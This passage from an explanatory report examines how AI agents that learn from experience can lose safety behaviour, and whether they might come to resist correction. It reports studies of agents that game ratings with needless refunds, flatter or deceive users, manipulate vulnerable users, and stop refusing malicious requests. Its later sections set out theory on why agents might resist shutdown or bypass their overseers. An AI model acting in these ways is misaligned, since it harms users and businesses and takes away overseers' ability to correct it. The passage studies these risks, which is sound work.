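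Transformer reported that the companies behind the leading chatbots don't let a model retrain itself on each conversation. They can still collect conversations and train a later version on them, which engineers can test before release. Cursor's retraining every few hours shows that these two approaches can become quite similar. At that pace, an operator could keep a person in charge of every release and still leave that person very little time to examine it.

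### Why learning causes forgetting

Catastrophic forgetting is a major reason companies don't simply let their models keep training, and it also affected SEAL. Zweiger and colleagues gave SEAL eight updates in a row, each on a new passage. After each update, they retested it on the earlier passages, and its performance on them declined gradually without collapsing.

A tiny model with two weights is enough to show how this happens. Suppose the shop's agent decides whether to refuse a request by computing a score:

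score = w₁ × x₁ + w₂ × x₂

Here x₁ is 1 if someone asks for an address, x₂ is 1 if the address belongs to another person, and each is 0 otherwise. The agent refuses if the score is above 0.5. After safety training, w₁ is 0.6 and w₂ is 0.4. A request for a neighbour's address scores 1, so the agent correctly refuses it. When a customer asks which address the shop has for her, the request scores 0.6, so the agent wrongly refuses it too.

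The shop decides to fix this by training the agent on requests from customers who want their own address, for which the score should be 0. After each example, the training algorithm changes each weight by

change in wᵢ = −η × (score − target) × xᵢ

where η is a small number that sets the speed of learning. In all of these examples x₂ is 0, so w₂ never changes. The algorithm lowers w₁ until it reaches 0, and customers can now get their own addresses. But a request for a neighbour's address scores only 0 + 0.4 = 0.4, and the agent hands the address over.

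The agent has forgotten a safety rule while learning something harmless. No example in the new training encouraged it to reveal other people's addresses, but none tested the old behaviour either, so nothing in the training preserved it. The agent could have handled both tasks correctly with w₁ at 0 and w₂ at 1, and the algorithm would have found these values if the shop had mixed in some requests for neighbours' addresses.

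A large model has billions of weights, and many of them contribute to many tasks, so an engineer can't work out the side effects by hand as we did here. *Beyond Static Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes three main families of remedies. Rehearsal mixes old examples into the new training, as the shop should have done, but the company has to keep those examples, which may be private. Regularization penalizes changes to weights that matter for earlier tasks. It needs no stored examples, but in the shop's case it would also limit the change to w₁ that the customer needed. The third family adds new weights for each task and leaves the old ones unchanged. This protects old abilities well, but the tasks help each other less and the model grows with each new task.

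Forgetting supports the claim that the fear is premature, because a model that loses something each time it learns will struggle to accumulate abilities over months of work. It also supports the fear, because learning new tasks can weaken a model's refusal of dangerous requests just as it can weaken anything else the model learned earlier. Shao and colleagues found harmful changes in agents that had trained on their own exercises, which is consistent with forgetting, though forgetting may not be the only cause.

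The operator is also more likely to notice when an agent loses a skill than when it loses a safeguard. Customers would complain the same day if the shop's agent forgot how to track parcels. But if it stopped protecting their addresses, nobody might notice until a stalker asked for one, and the stalker probably wouldn't report it.

Eliminating forgetting would help a system keep its safety training, but it would also remove one of the main limits on how much the system can learn. It wouldn't prevent the refund habit, which the agent acquired by learning something new, and it would preserve bad habits along with good ones.

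### What would show that systems now learn well

Since several products already have good memories, a fair test has to separate lasting improvement from the benefit of stored notes. A company could put a learning system to work for six months in a few unrelated jobs, such as bookkeeping, customer service and programming. It would also keep a frozen copy from the first day and give that copy the same notes. At the end, it would try both on new tasks from each job and calculate

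gain = score of the learning system − score of the frozen copy with the same notes

A clearly positive gain in every job would be strong evidence that the system had learned more than its notes contained. To show that this kind of learning is no longer immature, the gain should also keep growing as each update builds on the last, and it should come from the feedback that the jobs provide, without a prepared set of correct answers. The system should still do its earlier tasks and refuse dangerous requests as well as the frozen copy does. SEAL did worse on earlier passages as it learned new ones, and the self-rewriting model restarted from its original weights each time. The Darwin Gödel Machine did build on its earlier changes, but in one kind of work and with automatic tests to guide it.

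Small gains could add up without anyone noticing. In an earlier session, the 27-billion-weight model's accuracy rose by 1.1 points, and Fan and colleagues needed 3,920 answers from each version to show that this was probably not luck. A system that gained one point a month would be 12 points better after a year, yet a company running a few hundred test questions each month could easily fail to distinguish each gain from chance. The company should therefore compare the system with the version it originally approved, as well as with last month's.

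## Whether learning from experience weakens safe behaviour

An agent that gains only a point a month in ability may lose its caution much faster. Shao and colleagues gave agents dangerous requests before and after the agents had improved themselves. The agents generally did become more capable. One programming agent, for example, went from solving 23 of 50 software problems to 30. But the agents also became more willing to do harmful things when asked.

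The researchers used the same test, RedCode-Gen, for three of the four places where an agent can change. The test contains 160 requests for malicious software such as viruses and ransomware, and a separate language model judges whether the agent refused.

| What changed | Model | Refused before | Refused after | Refused after a simple fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Qwen2.5-Coder (7 billion weights) | 31.3% | 0.6% | not reported |
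| Weights | Qwen2.5-Coder (14 billion) | 32.5% | 5.0% | not reported |
| Memory | Qwen3-Coder (480 billion) | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory | Qwen2.5 (72 billion) | 46.3% | 11.9% | not reported |
| Workflow | Qwen2.5 (72 billion) | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

The Qwen3 model is the clearest case because it refused nearly every request before learning from experience. The others refused fewer than half at the start, so their refusal rates had less room to fall. The results also depend on how the test is set up, as the two rows for the 72-billion-weight model show. Before any learning, it refused 36.3% of requests in one experiment and 46.3% in the other. A difference of ten points may therefore mean little, but every fall in the table is larger than 27 points.

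### Gradual loss in the weights

The two Qwen2.5-Coder models had trained with Absolute-Zero, in which a model alternately sets and solves its own coding problems. Shao and colleagues also gave these models, and two others trained the same way, three broader tests of harmful requests. The share of safe answers fell in all twelve comparisons, by 2.7 to 11.6 percentage points. One test has more than 21,000 requests, so chance is not a plausible explanation. When the researchers repeated the training on two models and tested them every ten steps, safety declined gradually over 200 steps.

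The researchers looked through the problems and solutions that one model had generated and found only ordinary coding tasks, with nothing harmful among them. They then trained a fresh copy of the model in the standard way on the problems that the first copy had solved correctly. On HarmBench, a test of 400 harmful requests, the original model answered safely 70.5% of the time, the self-trained version 63.5%, and the copy with standard training 52.25%.

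Shao and colleagues suspect that the pressure to improve at any task weakens a model's safety training. Their comparison also suggests that autonomy was not the main cause, since standard training on the same exercises weakened safe behaviour more. This fits the account of forgetting in the previous section, where the shop's agent lost a privacy rule because none of its new examples called for it. An engineer who trains a model on harmless code runs the same risk, but she would normally test the model before releasing it.

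Some of the starting models were "base" versions, which had not received the usual training in refusing requests, so they are a poor guide to how well that training survives. But a 70-billion-weight Llama model that had received such training also became less safe after practising on planning tasks in model-generated environments.

The computer-using agent that practises on its own failures changed more visibly. Before this practice, it refused to insert a horrifying picture into an ordinary video to frighten viewers. Afterwards, it opened an image editor and started work. Across 140 risky tasks, the share in which it completed something unsafe rose from 39.5% to 55.3%. Part of this rise may reflect competence, because the agent also became much better at ordinary tasks. In one programming application, its success rate rose from 13.0% to 40.5%. A less capable agent sometimes avoids doing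 harm only because it can't complete the task, but that can't explain why this agent stopped refusing the video request.

One Absolute-Zero model's HarmBench score had dropped from 64.0% to 59.5%. The researchers gave it a short round of extra safety training on 1,000 examples, which raised the score to 62.75%. The remaining gap is only five requests out of 400 and could easily be chance, so the repair looks better than the partial success they describe. But this result comes from one small model on one test, and somebody had to notice the loss and supply the examples.

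### Memories that change decisions

The largest drop in refusals from a safe starting point came from memory alone. The Qwen3 agent worked on 50 software problems over three rounds and wrote down the strategies that had helped. The researchers then included these notes with each request for malicious software. The agent refused 87 of the 160 requests, down from 159, and successful attacks rose from 1 to 33. Most of the other answers presumably contained incomplete or irrelevant code.

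None of the notes concerned malicious software, and the model's weights had not changed, so the shop's remedy of deleting the notes should work here too. However, the notes may not have caused the whole fall. The instructions in the earlier test told the model only that it was a helpful coding assistant, while those in the later test also encouraged it to use lessons from past successes to complete the current task. This encouragement could weaken refusals by itself. To separate the two effects, the researchers would have needed a third test with the same encouragement and equally long notes about something irrelevant.

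Wording does seem to matter. When the researchers added an instruction that the memories were "for reference only" and that the agent must make an independent decision, refusals rose from 54.4% to 66.9% and successful attacks fell from 20.6% to 13.1%. The agent solved as many software problems as before, so the instruction doesn't seem to have made it less capable at that work. But it recovered little more than a quarter of the lost refusals.

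A second experiment tested for reward hacking, the same failure the refund agent showed. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases, ten each in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case gave a model six past interactions with their ratings, three successful and three unsuccessful, followed by a new request. In one run, GPT-5 acted against the interests of the user or the business in 14 of the 40 cases, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 39. Without the past interactions, none of the models did so in any case.

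In one medical case, a person who has been shot in the chest asks whether to go to hospital. In the records, patients had been more satisfied when the agent reassured them than when it sent them to an emergency room. Gemini 2.5 Pro offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing. Claude Sonnet 4 told the person to call an ambulance, explaining that safety must come before satisfaction scores. Yet it failed all ten customer-service cases. An unnecessary refund looks like generosity rather than the kind of danger that safety training covers, such as a gunshot wound.

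These results do not show how often a working agent would acquire such memories, because the researchers wrote the records themselves and made the wrong action look successful. The instructions for the service cases also defined success as a satisfaction score of 90 or more, so the model had been told to aim for a high score. The scoring is more reliable than the design, because although another language model judged the answers, safety researchers checked one run by hand and disagreed with it on at most two of the 40 cases for any model.

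### How one refund changed an agent

Shao and colleagues also let an agent build up its own memory over 100 simulated conversations. Each conversation went as follows:

1. A language model playing a customer described a problem or asked about a policy.
2. The agent saw the request, the past success rate of each action it could take, and examples of earlier successes and failures.
3. It chose an action, such as explaining the policy, arranging an exchange or giving a refund.
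4. The simulated customer rated the reply, and the rating went into the agent's memory.

After every ten conversations, the researchers tested the agent on ten standard questions. It behaved well through the first fifty conversations, but by the sixtieth its safety had dropped sharply. The researchers found in the logs that, between those two tests, the agent had given a refund to a customer with an unreasonable request and received a high rating. From this it learned the rule that refunds lead to high ratings. In the hand-written version of the same scenario, a model gave a refund to a customer who asked, "What is your exchange policy?"

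A hypothetical example shows how a single refund could have such a large effect. Suppose the agent has never given a refund, but has explained the shop's policy in 40 chats and earned a high rating in 30 of them. Explaining has a success rate of 30/40, or 75%. After one well-rated refund, the success rate for refunds is 1/1, or 100%. An agent that prefers the action with the best record then has a reason to give refunds to everyone. Refunds please customers, so the rate stays high and each new rating seems to confirm that refunds are the best choice.

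The rule is bad, partly because it rests on a single case. An engineer could hide any success rate based on fewer than twenty attempts, but this would probably only delay the failure, because customers like refunds. The more serious mistake is that the ratings come from the people who receive the money, and the agent's record doesn't include what the refunds cost the shop.

The self-trained models got worse slowly enough for a supervisor running regular tests to see the trend. The refund agent, however, passed five rounds of tests before it failed, so its earlier results gave no warning. The refund agent's result comes from a single simulated run with ten questions per test, and another run might have gone wrong earlier, later or not at all.

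Memory may also make agents invent results more often, although the increase in one test was too small to rely on. The researchers gave two models 30 tasks that required a tool, then disabled the tool. GPT-4.1 made up an answer in 18 tasks without memory and in 21 with a store of about 1,300 earlier plans. Qwen3-Coder did so in 19 tasks without the store and 22 with it.

### Tools and workflows

Shao and colleagues tested agents that write their own tools on 25 pairs of tasks. The first task in each pair was harmless and encouraged the agent to write a tool, for example one that unpacks a compressed file. The second was similar but contained a trap, such as a file built to overwrite the computer's passwords. Averaged over eight models, agents handled 65.5% of the second tasks unsafely, from 56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 76% for GPT-4o. The tool itself was flawed in about half of these failures,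 and in the rest the agent used a sound tool carelessly.

The 65.5% is evidence that these agents often program insecurely, but not that keeping tools makes them worse, because there is no matching figure for agents that write fresh code each time. Stored tools carry a particular risk because a tool that suits one job can be wrong for the next. In one example, an agent wrote a tool that removes names and telephone numbers from customer records, then reused it on medical records. The tool left in the patients' ages and postcodes, which someone might use to identify them.

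Agents also trusted other people's tools far too readily. The researchers hid malicious code in copies of eight popular software projects, 371 times in all, and asked agents to turn the projects into tools. The most careful model refused only 7.28% of the time. When the instructions also asked it to judge whether the project was safe, it refused 69.0% of the time. Its low refusal rate without that instruction was therefore due more to a lack of suspicion than to a lack of skill, though even with the instruction it accepted nearly a third of the malicious projects.

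The workflow result is the most surprising, because the new workflow looked harmless. AFlow, which searches automatically for better workflows, spent 20 rounds improving how a model solved programming exercises. The best workflow it found had the model write three solutions independently and then choose one. Accuracy on the exercises rose from 81.6% to 93.3%, but the refusal rate for malicious requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and the attack success rate rose from 54.4% to 83.1%.

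Shao and colleagues trace this to the choosing step, which favoured more detailed solutions. For a request for malicious software, the more detailed solution is the more harmful one. In one case the chooser passed over code that merely printed a message and picked code that contacted an attacker's server. A rough calculation suggests how strong this effect could be. If each attempt refuses with probability 0.363, the attempts are independent, and the chooser always prefers code to a refusal, the whole system refuses only when all three attempts do:

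0.363³ ≈ 0.048

That is 4.8%, close to the 5.6% the researchers observed. The match is partly luck, because real attempts at the same request would tend to turn out the same way, and other features of the new workflow may have contributed. Still, the calculation shows that a workflow can stop refusing most of the requests it used to refuse, even if none of its parts becomes less safe. When the researchers told the chooser to avoid harmful solutions, refusals rose only to 13.1%.

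### Newer models

All of these experiments used models from 2025 or earlier. In February 2026, the same Shanghai laboratory repeated some of them on eleven newer models. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) again used an automated judge and 40 cases with misleading memories. Several people worked on both studies, so this is not an independent replication. The table gives the number of unsafe responses out of 40 for some of the models, calculated from the published percentages.

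| Model | No memory | With memory | With memory and a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4 | 25 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 | 31 | 15 |
| Grok 4 | 5 | 30 | 23 |
| Kimi K2 | 6 | 26 | 26 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 5 | 31 | 33 |
| Average of all eleven | 5.0 | 26.5 | 21.3 |

Ten of the eleven models did worse with the memories. In customer service, each of those ten gave an unsafe response in at least 90% of cases, though almost none had done so without the memories. Warning the models helped some a great deal and others not at all, and Seed-OSS-36B became slightly worse.

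Claude Sonnet 4.5 is an exception. It failed none of the cases, whereas its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, had failed 23 of 40 in the earlier study. So a misleading memory does not always corrupt a model's decisions. The reason for the improvement is unclear. Anthropic may have trained the model to reason better about its goals, or the model may have recognised the cases as artificial, in which case it might do worse in a real shop. Newer models are also not reliably better. GPT-5.2 failed 25 cases, whereas GPT-5 had failed 14 in one run of the earlier study.

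Claude Sonnet 4.5 wasn't safe in every respect either. It handled 40% of the trapped tool tasks unsafely, with or without a safety reminder. It also accepted 86% of the projects with hidden malicious code, but only 3% with the reminder. For Kimi K2, the same reminder reduced the figure only from 88% to 87%. Liu and colleagues report that the unsafe rate was zero in both tests before the agents began to evolve. For the trapped tasks, that is little evidence that the agents were safer then, because Liu and colleagues counted only harm from tools that an agent had stored and reused, and an agent without stored tools can't cause such harm.

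The same researchers found one case in which learning did not weaken safety. They ran agents for 48 hours on Moltbook, a discussion site where AI agents write the posts. The agents used OpenClaw, an open-source program that keeps an agent's basic instructions in a file the agent can edit. Some agents rewrote this file in response to what they read. The researchers tested one agent's revised file in four models, using 30 web pages with hidden instructions meant to trick the agent into actions such as revealing passwords.

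The revised file made the models slightly harder to fool. DeepSeek-V3.2 obeyed the hidden instructions on four pages instead of seven, and the smallest model on ten instead of sixteen. The other two models each obeyed them on one fewer page. This was a small test of one file, but the result has a plausible explanation. Of the 100 most popular posts on the site, 34 were about safety and 12 about attacks, so the agents had been reading a lot of advice to be careful. Learning from experience can evidently make agents more cautious when that experience encourages caution, which an online shop's ratings rarely do.

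### Improvement loops that lose rare cases

An agent can lose its refusals while its overall scores rise. A study at Massachusetts General Hospital, *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agentic Workflows for Clinical Symptom Detection* (Cagan, Fard and colleagues, 2026), helps to explain how. It examined Pythia, a program that improves a language model's instructions for finding a symptom in doctors' notes. Pythia starts with only the symptom's name. In each round, it tries its instructions on 200 notes that clinicians have labelled, has the model explain its mistakes, and rewrites the instructions. The researchers then tested each version on 200 other notes.

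They measured performance with a score called F1:

F1 = 2 × TP / (2 × TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of cases the program finds, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of cases it misses. The score ranges from 0, when the program finds no cases, to 1, when it makes no errors. Between the first round and the seventh, the score fell from 0.75 to 0.41 for shortness of breath, from 0.72 to 0.60 for chest pain, and from 0.25 to 0.09 for brain fog, the mental cloudiness that some people have after Covid. Brain fog was the rarest of the three, appearing in 3% of notes, and its results varied the most, with the program finding every case in some rounds and none in two.

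In the rounds where the program found no cases, it was still right about at least 95% of the notes. *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agents* (2026), by the Clinical Augmented Intelligence research group, points out that a program which never reports a condition found in 3% of patients is right 97% of the time. Dangerous requests to an online shop's agent are much rarer than that. If one customer in ten thousand asks for a neighbour's address, an agent that stops refusing such requests loses a hundredth of a percentage point of accuracy. It may gain far more by answering everyone else faster.

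The hospital researchers tried two ways to stabilize the process. In the first, another agent watched the scores and told the program to change direction whenever it stopped improving. For brain fog, this produced the best score yet on the practice notes (0.47) but a score of zero on the others. In the second, the program completed all seven rounds, and a selector then chose the version with the best practice score. This prevented the collapse, but for all three symptoms the selector chose the version from the first round, so the six later rounds contributed nothing to the final result.

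The group concludes that people should let an unstable process run and then pick the best outcome. That is good advice for a program reading old notes on a hospital computer, where a bad version hurts nobody. But if an agent is already ordering drugs, its bad versions do damage before anyone can pick the best one. The group also calls the instability a fundamental failure of self-improving AI, which is a broad claim to base on one language model, three symptoms and 400 notes. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Study*, the same group's system worked without human help on another task, detecting cognitive decline in clinical notes, and reached more than 90% of expert-level accuracy.

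### Learning from users' approval

Customer ratings misled the refund agent in a simulation, and something similar happened to ChatGPT in public. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model most ChatGPT users were using at the time. Users quickly noticed that it had started flattering people, and they posted examples of it admiring terrible business ideas and congratulating people who said they had stopped taking their medication. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

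In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published that May, OpenAI explained that the update had included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, had together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping flattery in check. Its automated tests gave good results, and the users who tried the update beforehand seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway.

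People collected the ratings, trained GPT-4o, tested it and decided to release it, but they failed to stop the flattery. An agent that retrained itself on ratings after every conversation would have had none of those human checks. However, OpenAI was able to withdraw the update quickly because it had kept the previous version.

Earlier simulations had produced worse behaviour. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained fairly small language models to win approval from simulated users. In one setting, a model learned to tell users that it had made a booking when the booking had failed. In another, a model learned to encourage harmful behaviour, such as taking drugs, in users who were already inclined towards it. When only 2% of users responded well to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate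 those users while behaving properly with almost everyone else. Adding safety training or filtering out bad examples helped in some cases but led to subtler manipulation in others.

A short calculation shows why approval rewards this. Suppose an honest assistant gets a thumbs-up from 80% of ordinary users, but from only 30% of the 2% who want encouragement to do something harmful. Its average approval is

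0.98 × 0.80 + 0.02 × 0.30 = 0.790

A second assistant treats ordinary users in exactly the same way and tells the others what they want to hear, so that 90% of them approve. Its average is

0.98 × 0.80 + 0.02 × 0.90 = 0.802

Training on approval therefore favours the second assistant. A company that compares the two assistants will see a small improvement, and if its staff read a hundred random conversations, an average of two will come from affected users. GPT-4o's flattery was easy to catch because many people received it.

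Approval is a poor measure of benefit because people give it too early and with too little knowledge. A user rates medical advice before she knows whether it worked, and she asked for it because she could not judge the matter herself. Someone else may also bear the cost, as the shop does with refunds. A thumbs-down is still useful, since it usually means something went wrong. But a system that gets better at earning thumbs-up will eventually find answers that people like but would be better off without. The simulated users were language models, so we can't assume that real people would be as easy to manipulate, or that a model would identify them as readily. The GPT-4o case shows only that flattery, a milder problem, occurs with real users.

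### From drift to loss of control

There is good evidence that ordinary learning can make an agent less safe, even without harmful data or an attacker. But an agent that stops refusing requests has become more obedient. An agent that will write a virus for anyone who asks may also stop when its owner tells it to. The loss of refusals therefore makes misuse and accidents more likely, but it does not show that people are losing the ability to correct the system. The researchers could switch off the agent in all of these experiments, and they did not test whether an agent that had become less safe would still accept correction.

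An experiment could directly test whether learning from experience weakens safe behaviour. Researchers would start with an agent that nearly always accepts correction and give it a thousand ordinary tasks on an isolated computer, letting it learn from customers' ratings. One version would learn through its memory and another through its weights. The researchers would compare both with a copy that does not learn and a copy given equally long but irrelevant notes. After every hundred tasks, they would save each version and test how it responds to harmful requests and to instructions from its owner to stop halfway through a task, hand over its memory for editing, or let an earlier version replace it.

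The ratings should be realistic, so customers would give low marks when the owner interrupts a task. Ordinary learning might then lead the agent to treat interruption as a failure, even though nobody would reward it for resisting. The test would also need to be much larger than those described here. If acceptance of correction fell from 99% to 97%, researchers would need about 760 instructions per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. A test with 10 or even 40 questions would almost certainly miss it.

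If refusals fell while acceptance of correction stayed the same, drift would be a serious product-safety problem but a weak reason to fear losing control. If both fell, the refund habit would be an early sign of a much worse problem, the loss of control itself. If acceptance of correction fell only in the version that learned by updating its weights, a company would have a strong reason to let its agents keep notes but not retrain themselves.

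## Whether a learning system would come to resist correction

Until someone runs an experiment of this kind, the belief that learning could lead a system to resist correction rests mainly on theory. The theory assumes only that a machine has a goal and some ability to learn or plan how to reach it, not that it has feelings or an instinct for survival. Some theoretical results are reassuring, but most of those apply to machines unlike the online shop's agent.

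### Why most goals favour staying switched on

Stuart Russell sums up the argument by saying that a robot can't fetch the coffee if it is dead. Even if the robot places no value on its own existence, staying switched on helps it fetch the coffee or do almost any other task. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) called tendencies such as self-preservation "drives" and expected them in any sufficiently advanced AI system "unless explicitly counteracted".

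Bostrom gave the best-known version of the idea, which philosophers call instrumental convergence. It holds that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue the same intermediate goals. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), Bostrom's list of these consists of self-preservation, keeping one's goals intact, thinking better, improving technology and acquiring resources.

The second item on the list is the least obvious. Suppose the shop's agent can plan ahead, aims for high ratings, and learns that the shop is about to make it aim for low costs instead. It can predict that it would then stop giving refunds and its ratings would fall. That would be a loss according to its current aim, so it has a reason to prevent the change even though nobody programmed it to protect that aim.

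A simple formula shows how much this argument establishes. Let V be the value of finishing the work, by the agent's own measure, and let g be the chance that someone switches it off first. Suppose the agent could lower that chance to f by interfering, at a cost of k. Interfering pays if

(g − f) × V > k

If V is 100, g is 20% and f is 5%, the left side is 15. An agent that loses nothing by interfering has a reason to interfere, whatever its goal is. But if its training has made tampering with the switch count as a loss of 20, it will leave the switch alone. Instrumental convergence implies that the left side is usually positive, but it doesn't give the size of the left side or the value of k. *The Veto Variable*, which defends a version of the argument, concedes that it yields "an incentive, not a prediction".

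*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) examines a theorem proved by the philosopher Elliott Thornley. The theorem shows that, under six assumptions, an agent will reliably try to stop anyone from pressing its shutdown button if it prefers what it expects to happen when nobody presses it. Most of the assumptions are familiar ones about consistent preferences and planning. But Thornley also assumes that the agent cares only about results, not about whether it has tampered with the button. If training gave an agent a strong enough aversion to tampering, the theorem would not apply to it.

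Thorstad compares such an agent to his dog, who would like to eat something disgusting from the pavement but drops it when asked. An agent might similarly prefer to go on working unless someone asks it to stop. It might also have several goals, including respect for people's wishes, which could outweigh self-preservation. Fear of a catastrophe also requires a stronger claim than that an agent would usually avoid shutdown. The agent would have to resist shutdown even when carrying on would cause a catastrophe, which would ruin many of its own goals. The shop's agent, for example, would get no ratings if it had no customers left. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) likewise concludes that the leading arguments do not establish this stronger claim.

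These objections show that the argument is incomplete, but not that agents will accept correction. They rely on training to give an agent an aversion to tampering or a respect for people's wishes, and later training can weaken either one. Shao and colleagues found that agents lost many of their refusals while learning ordinary tasks. If an aversion to tampering weakened in the same way, and k fell from 20 to 10 in the example, the agent would begin to interfere even though its goal had not changed. Nobody has shown that this happens, but it is a plausible way for drift to turn into resistance.

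### Learning to avoid interruptions

A system might also learn to avoid interruptions without planning, or even without knowing it has an off switch. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that could do this. The robot can sort boxes indoors for a reward of 0.6, or go outside and carry boxes in for a reward of 1. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it gets no reward for the trip.

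The owner wants the robot to go outside. But if the robot averages over wet and dry days, going outside is worth only 5, so it learns to stay indoors. The person who rescued it from the rain has unintentionally taught it to avoid the place where people interrupt it. A robot that could reach its own shutdown button might learn to disable the button for the same reason.

Whether this happens depends on the rule by which the robot learns. Orseau and Armstrong compare two standard rules, called Sarsa and Q-learning. Both keep an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total reward that will follow if the robot takes action a in situation s. After each step, they adjust it as follows:

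Sarsa: Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) × Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × Q(s′, a′)]

Q-learning: Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) × Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × max Q(s′, b)]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new situation, α is the speed of learning, and γ is the weight given to later rewards, which we set to 1 in this example. The rules differ only in the last term. Sarsa uses a′, the action the robot takes next. Q-learning uses the highest estimate for any action b available in the new situation, whether or not the robot takes that action.

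Going outside gives the robot no reward in itself. Once there, it gets 10 for carrying a box and 0 for stopping. When it rains, the person forces the robot to stop. Sarsa averages a 10 into its estimate for going outside on dry days and a 0 on wet ones, so the estimate settles around 5. Q-learning averages in a 10 every time, because carrying a box was still the best action available, even when the robot was forced to stop. Its estimate stays at 10, and the robot keeps going outside. A small change would make Sarsa do the same. When someone interrupts the robot, the update should use an action the robot would have chosen itself instead of the one it was forced to take.

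This result depends on how the software records an interruption. It must record that the robot took the action "stop", as though the robot had decided to. If it instead records that the robot tried to carry a box and received nothing, Q-learning will lower its estimate for carrying boxes to about 5, and it too will keep the robot indoors.

The theorem has other conditions. There must be a finite number of situations, each of which the robot can reach from every other, and the rewards must have limits. The learning speed must fall over time, but not so fast that learning stops early. The robot must also try every action in every situation again and again, without end, while increasingly choosing the actions it rates best. Constant interruptions could prevent this, so the robot must sometimes ignore the button, especially at first. Under one schedule that the proof allows, the chance that a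 press takes effect after n visits to a situation is

1 − 1/√n

Under this schedule, the button works 90% of the time after 100 visits and 99% after 10,000. Other schedules make it more reliable early on, but the theorem guarantees only that interruptions will stop affecting the robot's choices in the long run.

Many real systems would not meet these conditions. A robot that can permanently destroy its stop button can reach a situation that cannot be undone. A hospital would not accept a stop button that fails one time in ten. Orseau and Armstrong also leave open whether other learning methods can easily be made safe, such as those that adjust an agent's behavior directly instead of estimating the value of each action. Developers who train language models by reinforcement learning mostly use methods of that type.

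The theorem settles even less about agents with written memories. Suppose the shop's agent stores the note "Offered a refund, manager stopped the chat, no rating received". The language model reads the note before its next chat, and neither update rule controls what it concludes. It might conclude that the refund was wrong, which is what the manager intended, or that it should complete refunds faster.

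Deleting all notes about interruptions would not fully solve the problem either. Orseau and Armstrong warn that removing interrupted episodes from a learner's records is likely to introduce its own bias. If the manager stops only the chats that are going badly, the remaining notes will make the agent's record look almost perfect. The agent could also find out about the interruptions from another source, such as an email from the manager.

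A deeper difficulty is that a safely interruptible learner acts as if nobody will interrupt it again. That is ideal for the robot in the rain, because the person did not mean to teach it anything. But a manager who stops a needless refund usually wants the agent to learn from being stopped.

### When a machine gains by deferring

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, 2016) treats an interruption as useful information. It models a robot that tries to do what a person wants but is unsure what that is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for the person to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

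If the person never makes a mistake, waiting for the person's decision is at least as good for the robot as acting immediately. The person allows good actions and prevents bad ones, so the robot gains by waiting whenever it has any real doubt about which kind its action is. It accepts the off switch because of its goal, without a separate rule telling it to obey.

People do make mistakes, however. Suppose an action is worth either +10 or −10 to the person, the robot thinks it is good with probability p, and the person makes the wrong decision 5% of the time. The expected values are

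acting: 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10

deferring: 0.95 × 10p − 0.05 × 10(1 − p) = 10p − 0.5

When the robot is 60% confident, acting is worth 2 and deferring is worth 5.5, so it should defer. At 99%, acting is worth 9.8 and deferring is worth 9.4, so it should bypass the person. The two options are equal at 95%, where the robot is as likely to be wrong as the person.

A system is sometimes right not to let a person switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't give the toddler an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends their model to any belief the robot might hold and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice of whether to defer to the human depends on only five statistics.

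But a robot that learns can quickly lose its reason to defer. Suppose it starts out 60% confident that an action is good (odds of 3 to 2), then sees four results that are each twice as likely if the action is good. Its odds double four times, to 24 to 1, or 96%. Acting is now worth 9.2 and deferring 9.1.

The robot is right to trust itself if its evidence is sound, but the shop's ratings are not sound evidence. An agent that treated each high rating as a sign that the refund was right could become 96% confident after four ratings and bypass a manager who was correct. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an overconfident agent will be difficult to correct. Misleading feedback can therefore teach an agent a bad habit and also make it too sure of itself to accept correction.

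Learning can also give a machine more reason to defer. If the robot learns that the person errs only 0.5% of the time, deferring at 99% confidence is worth 9.85, slightly more than acting. The potential harm matters even more. If a bad action does 1,000 units of harm instead of 10, and the person again errs 5% of the time, the robot should defer until it is about 99.95% confident. A drug-ordering agent that understood how much damage an overdose does would therefore have a strong reason to ask a pharmacist.

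Designers could deliberately try to keep a machine uncertain. In the model, this makes the machine less useful, and the loss is greater when it has more actions to choose from. Thorstad argues that technical solutions to the shutdown problem generally carry a high "safety tax" of this kind, so it matters whether the problem is serious enough to justify that loss.

The model assumes that the person's decision about the off switch is the robot's only source of information about what she wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that if there are other sources, the robot might do better to disable the switch, learn what it needs to know, and then decide. This limitation is especially important for systems that learn from their interactions, because those interactions continually provide such information.

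The robot in the model is also trying to serve the person who holds the switch, whereas the shop's agent is trying to earn ratings from customers. When the manager blocks a refund, the agent learns nothing about whether the customer would have been pleased. If a refund is worth 4 points to the agent and the manager blocks half of all refunds without regard to ratings, asking permission reduces the expected gain from 4 points to 2. The model's result is a good argument for building machines that are unsure what people want, but it doesn't show that an ordinary agent rewarded for ratings will defer to its manager.

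### Agents that guard their goals

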